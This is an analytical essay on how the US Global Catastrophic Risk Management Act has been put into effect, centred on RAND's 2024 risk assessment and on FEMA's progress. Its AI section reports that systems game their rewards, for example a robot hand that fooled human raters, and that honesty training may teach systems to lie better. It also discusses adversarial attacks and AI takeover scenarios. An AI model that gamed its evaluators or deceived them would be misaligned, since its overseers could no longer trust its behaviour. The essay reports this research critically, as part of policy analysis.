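In *Will federal legislation providing for the establishment of a US interagency committee*, a question on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open, users estimated the chance that such a law would pass before 1 January 2023. The question closed "No" nine days after Biden signed the Act. The site gave no reason, but the most likely explanation is that the committee had been cut from the bill. The Act requires officials to coordinate with each other but does not give them a chair, meetings or any duties as a group.

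It is also possible that the site's staff saw that S. 4488 had stalled and overlooked the defense law, although "No" was the right answer either way. The final crowd forecast of 99.94 percent for "No" is just as hard to interpret. Some forecasters may have read the final text, and others may have thought the bill was dead. Only 42 people took part, compared with an average of 206 for the site's older questions. Whoever wrote the question reasonably treated the committee as the bill's central feature, since the bill's official purpose was to establish an interagency committee "and for other purposes", but the committee was left out of what became law.

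## What the government has done under the law

The main public result of the Act is *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study of six threats by RAND, a nonprofit research organization. The study concluded that global catastrophic risk has been rising and will probably rise further over the next decade, but it did not give the cumulative 30-year estimate that the Act requires. No catastrophic incident annex, exercise report or set of recommendations to Congress has been found, though DHS may have done some of this work without publishing it.

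FEMA and DHS's Science and Technology Directorate commissioned the study from a research center that RAND runs for DHS. RAND announced it in a newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk*, on 31 October 2024, ten months after the Act's deadline.

The RAND study may not be the report the Act calls for. The Act makes the Secretary of Homeland Security responsible for that report, and Willis and colleagues wrote only that their analysis would help inform FEMA's response to the Act. They added that their results did not necessarily reflect official DHS opinion. The Secretary may have sent Congress the RAND study, a separate report or nothing, and the Act does not require DHS to publish what it sends.

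### How RAND studied the risks

Willis and colleagues reviewed unclassified research and did not poll experts. On 11 September 2023, they searched databases, mainly for peer-reviewed work published since 2013. The largest set of results contained 251 papers on climate change, 178 on asteroids and comets, 114 on nuclear war, 108 on pandemics, 88 on AI and 16 on supervolcanoes. They later added some newer material, including President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI.

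The assessment covered four kinds of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, breakdown of economies and governments, and loss of human capability, which includes health and control over one's surroundings. Counting only deaths would have left out disasters that kill relatively few people but bring organized society to a halt.

Their most important choice was to describe how each catastrophe might unfold and where someone could intervene, rather than make probabilities the main product. They said the evidence for many of these threats was so thin that they would have had little confidence in any figure, including one from a structured survey of experts. They also argued that the threats arise in such different ways that ranking them by probability would hide more than it revealed.

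This is a reasonable way to help planners, who can act on a weak point in a chain of events without knowing the odds of the whole chain. It is less useful to a member of Congress deciding how to divide money between pandemics and asteroids, who needs at least a rough idea of which is more likely.

### Five of the six threats

The firmest numbers are for natural hazards. Willis and colleagues put the chance of a supervolcanic eruption at about 1 in 15,000 per year, or 0.2 percent over 30 years. An asteroid about 3 kilometers wide, large enough to devastate the world, hits roughly every 10 million years. One about 30 meters wide, which could destroy a city, hits about once a century. They expected the volcanic risk to stay constant and the asteroid risk to stay constant or fall as detection improves.

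Influenza pandemics are much more likely. They cited estimates of a 1 percent chance each year of one that kills about 6 million people or more, and a less than 0.02 percent chance of one as deadly as the 1918 pandemic. If those odds held for 30 years, the chances would be about 26 percent and at most 0.6 percent. They had no comparable figures for laboratory accidents or engineered diseases, which they thought were becoming more likely.

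Estimates of the risk of nuclear war vary widely. The mathematician Martin Hellman put it at around 1 percent per year, with a range of 0.3 to 3 percent. Over 30 years, that range amounts to about 9 to 60 percent. In a forecasting tournament, specialists gave a 3.4 percent chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2050, while superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave 0.83 percent. These figures are not strictly comparable, because a nuclear war could fall short of a global catastrophe.

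Willis and colleagues thought that nuclear war with existing arsenals was unlikely to cause human extinction. But they noted a 1976 estimate by the physicist Bernard Feld, which implies that about 60,000 one-megaton explosions at ground level could cover all the Earth's land with lethal fallout. The United States and the Soviet Union could have built that many weapons of this size during the Cold War. Willis and colleagues expected the nuclear risk to grow as arsenals expand and arms control weakens.

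The Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment describes 2°C of warming as likely, with effects that would be catastrophic in some regions but not globally. It puts the chance of more than 4°C at under 1 percent and says that such warming could have catastrophic results. It projects that climate risk, too, will increase over the next decade.

### AI as a multiplier of other threats

Willis and colleagues treated AI differently because, unlike an asteroid, it has no physical effect of its own and does harm only through what people or machines do with it. So they described it mainly as something that makes other dangers worse, either because someone uses it to cause a catastrophe or because it influences important systems in ways that conflict with human goals.

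They listed five weaknesses behind these dangers. AI can give harmful information to malicious people. It can also pursue the wrong goal, because designers have to reward something measurable that only approximates what they want. In one experiment, researchers trained a robot hand to grab a ball by rewarding it when a human observer thought it had succeeded. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like a successful grab. Training AI to be honest has a similar problem, because evaluators can only punish the lies they notice and may end up training the system to lie better.

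AI can also fail in conditions that its training did not cover, and attackers can trick it. Researchers made a self-driving car's vision system miss a stop sign by putting stickers on it. Errors can be hard to find and fix because even a system's developers often cannot explain its decisions, and retraining may hide a fault instead of removing it.

Most of these examples are small failures, so the case for catastrophic risk depends on how AI might interact with other threats. The link to nuclear war is the most convincing. An AI system could wrongly report an incoming attack and lead a president to retaliate. A government could also start a war because it overestimated the ability of its AI to find and destroy all of an enemy's missiles. If leaders trust AI too much, either scenario could happen even without AI that is smarter than people.

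The evidence on pandemics is weaker. Willis and colleagues described an experiment in which researchers rewarded a drug-discovery AI model for toxicity, and it produced designs for chemical weapons. But chemicals don't spread from person to person, so the experiment is weak evidence about pandemics. They also cited a 2023 RAND study in which a language model made mistakes about which disease to choose for an attack and how to obtain it. They concluded that information alone was not enough, since an attacker would still have to make the weapon. FEMA's *2024 National Preparedness Report* put more emphasis on the danger, warning that AI could make it substantially easier for non-experts to design or acquire biological, chemical and nuclear weapons.

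Willis and colleagues also considered damage to the environment, the economy and critical infrastructure. Their economic example was Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in a day in 2012 because of faulty software. They thought the risk of AI turning such disruptions into a global catastrophe would depend more on how fragile and interconnected the systems already were than on any revolutionary ability.

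They were most skeptical about AI taking control from humanity. They called its likelihood over a century unknowable, but found "no compelling evidence" that it could happen within 30 years, and described such scenarios as thought exercises. They also cited 2016 and 2022 surveys of AI researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. In another study, participants put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5 percent.

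This skepticism is hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. Willis and colleagues called the risk from AI deeply uncertain and warned elsewhere that low confidence should not be mistaken for low probability. A lack of evidence about takeover is therefore a reason to be unsure about the next 30 years, not to be reassured. The two sources they cited for the 30-year claim also give it little support. One is about whether AI could be conscious and the other is about whether new abilities appear as suddenly as they seem to, but an AI system could become dangerous without being conscious or improving in sudden jumps.

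Their view of AI takeover also affected their advice. They considered response and recovery "not applicable" to AI because the possible paths to catastrophe were too uncertain. But they had already described AI contributing to nuclear war, pandemics and power failures, and governments can prepare for these whatever the cause.

### How the study compares with the Act

| What the Act requires | What the 2024 assessment contains |
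|---|---|
| Cumulative catastrophic and existential risk over 30 years | No combined estimate |
| Likelihood and consequences of the main threats, where feasible | Figures for natural hazards, wide ranges for nuclear war, surveys for AI |
| A list of all potential threats, even very unlikely ones | Six threats |
| Explanations in technical and lay terms | Largely met |
| A 10-year forecast in words and numbers | Direction of change for each threat, with no overall figure |
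| Limits of the analysis and how to overcome them | Met, mainly through proposals for research |
| Recommended legislation, where appropriate | None in the main recommendations |

The missing cumulative estimate is the most serious gap. Willis and colleagues acknowledged that the Act requires an assessment covering the next 30 years, but their list of tasks from the Act includes estimates for individual threats and omits the cumulative one. The Act's exception for estimates that are not feasible does not apply to the cumulative estimate.

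They had good reasons to distrust a single number, since Hellman's range for nuclear war alone would make any total extremely uncertain. But they could have given a range and explained what produced it. That would have shown Congress that nuclear war, pandemics and AI account for nearly all of the risk and the disagreement about it, while supervolcanoes and large asteroids barely affect the total.

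The list of threats is also too short. The study uses a severe solar storm to illustrate ways of managing risk, but does not assess how likely one is or how much harm it would do. RAND did better at explaining the risks to ordinary readers. It included a glossary in the study and published a 12-page summary by Espinosa, Lathrop and colleagues.

These duties belong to DHS, so it may have filled some or all of the gaps in a separate report to Congress. But judged by the published study alone, DHS has met the requirement in part.

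Willis and colleagues recommended that governments use comprehensive risk assessments, fund a coordinated research program, make plans where the evidence is good enough, cooperate more internationally and adapt their planning to uncertainties that research cannot remove. They did not propose a budget or name an agency to lead the work. The recommendation to make plans where the evidence is good enough applies best to smaller asteroids, the regional effects of volcanoes and worsening storms, which are among the least catastrophic dangers in the study. For AI and engineered pandemics, they suggested testing plans against many scenarios.

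### Pielke's reading

Roger Pielke called the study well done and an excellent starting point, and focused mainly on what it said about climate change. He pointed out that Willis and colleagues did not identify climate change as an existential risk. For a global health catastrophe, they had considered a threshold of a quarter of the population, or about 2 billion deaths, and found no published study suggesting that climate change could kill that many people in a single event. Even cumulative deaths over a century would not reach the threshold.

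Pielke's reading is fair on extinction, but it can make the lesser category, global catastrophic risk, seem less serious than it is. A global catastrophe under the Act need not kill billions of people, and Willis and colleagues thought warming above 4°C could be catastrophic. One of Pielke's readers asked whether Congress could now treat climate legislation as less urgent. The study gives little support for that, since it lists climate change among the risks that are increasing.

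Pielke also praised the study's independence, contrasting it with the US National Climate Assessment, which Pielke said political appointees and activists had heavily influenced. RAND's researchers work at some distance from government, but DHS and FEMA paid for the study, and its authors thanked several officials from both for their advice. There is no sign that those officials changed the findings.

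### The annex, the exercise and the changes at FEMA

The rest of the Act depends on the catastrophic incident annex, the plan for civilians. The duty to write it is still in force and appears in PolicyRisk's *Enhanced Catastrophic Incident Annex*, a copy of the relevant section of the U.S. Code updated in September 2026. DHS has no deadline for writing the annex and may have written it without publishing it.

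There are few other signs of progress. The executive summary of the FEMA preparedness report does not mention the Act, although it lists mass care, public warnings and infrastructure as priorities and the annex has to cover similar problems. FEMA was also very busy. Since January 2020 it had rarely had fewer than 836 disaster declarations open at once, and the number peaked at 1,016 in 2022.

FEMA began a National Level Exercise, a large test of the country's disaster response, in April 2026. According to the policy news site Legis1, it tests whether federal, state and private organizations can coordinate. Nothing links it to the Act, and it would meet the Act's exercise requirement only if it tested the strategy in the annex. The Act's own exercise, and the report on it, must wait for the annex. Legis1 also reported a Congressional Research Service finding that the government has no formal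 system for tracking lessons from National Level Exercises.

FEMA's future has been in doubt since President Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. On the fourth day of his new term, Trump called for dissolving the agency in its current form, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* (2026). He also set up a council to review the agency and dismissed every member of the advisory council that Congress had created for it, according to the service's *FEMA Review Council* (2026). In February 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, added the delivery of disaster assistance to its list of high-risk areas, partly because of hurricanes and wildfires.

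The review council approved its final report on 7 May 2026 and wanted its changes phased in over two to three years. According to KPMG's *Navigating the FEMA Review Council Final Report* (2026), FEMA would concentrate on catastrophic incidents, while state and local governments would take primary responsibility for other disasters. Concentrating on catastrophes could help the annex by making extreme disasters a larger part of FEMA's work. Shifting other disasters to state and local governments would help only if states build up their own capacity, and even then planners would have to assume that a catastrophe had left state governments barely functioning.

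A House committee approved a bill to overhaul FEMA in September 2025, but no senator had introduced a companion bill by May 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. The upheaval may well have slowed work on the annex, but it cannot explain why no annex appeared in the two years before Trump took office.

Advocates remained interested in the law. Global Shield, the group with almost the same name as the Action Fund's 2022 campaign, received a $550,000 grant and met members of Congress, FEMA and RAND in September 2024. The meeting probably had little effect on the RAND study's findings, because RAND had run its literature searches a year earlier and published the study in October 2024. It is unclear whether the meeting influenced DHS's later actions.

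### Is ten years too long?

The next assessment is not due until December 2033. That is far too long to wait for AI, but soon enough for supervolcanoes and asteroids, since their underlying odds hardly change in a decade. DHS could respond separately if astronomers found an object heading for Earth.

In November 2026 the evaluation group METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. METR measures the length of tasks that an AI model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. It found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The length was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

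METR's tasks are mostly in software, and AI's ability to complete longer tasks does not translate directly into a higher chance of catastrophe. But the RAND study's conclusions about AI depended heavily on what models could do. Its evidence that language models were poor guides to biological weapons came from 2023, and it doubted that AI takeover was a realistic concern within 30 years partly because of the limits of the systems known at the time. Policy also changed quickly. The study described Biden's executive order as a step toward safety standards, and Trump revoked the order less than three months after RAND published the study.

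An update every year or two, as Pielke recommended, would suit AI much better. Reviewing all six threats that often would waste effort on the slow-moving ones, so DHS could update the AI and biotechnology chapters annually and the others less often. Nothing in the Act prevents this before 2033, but unless Congress requires it, DHS would have to find the money and staff for work it could legally postpone.
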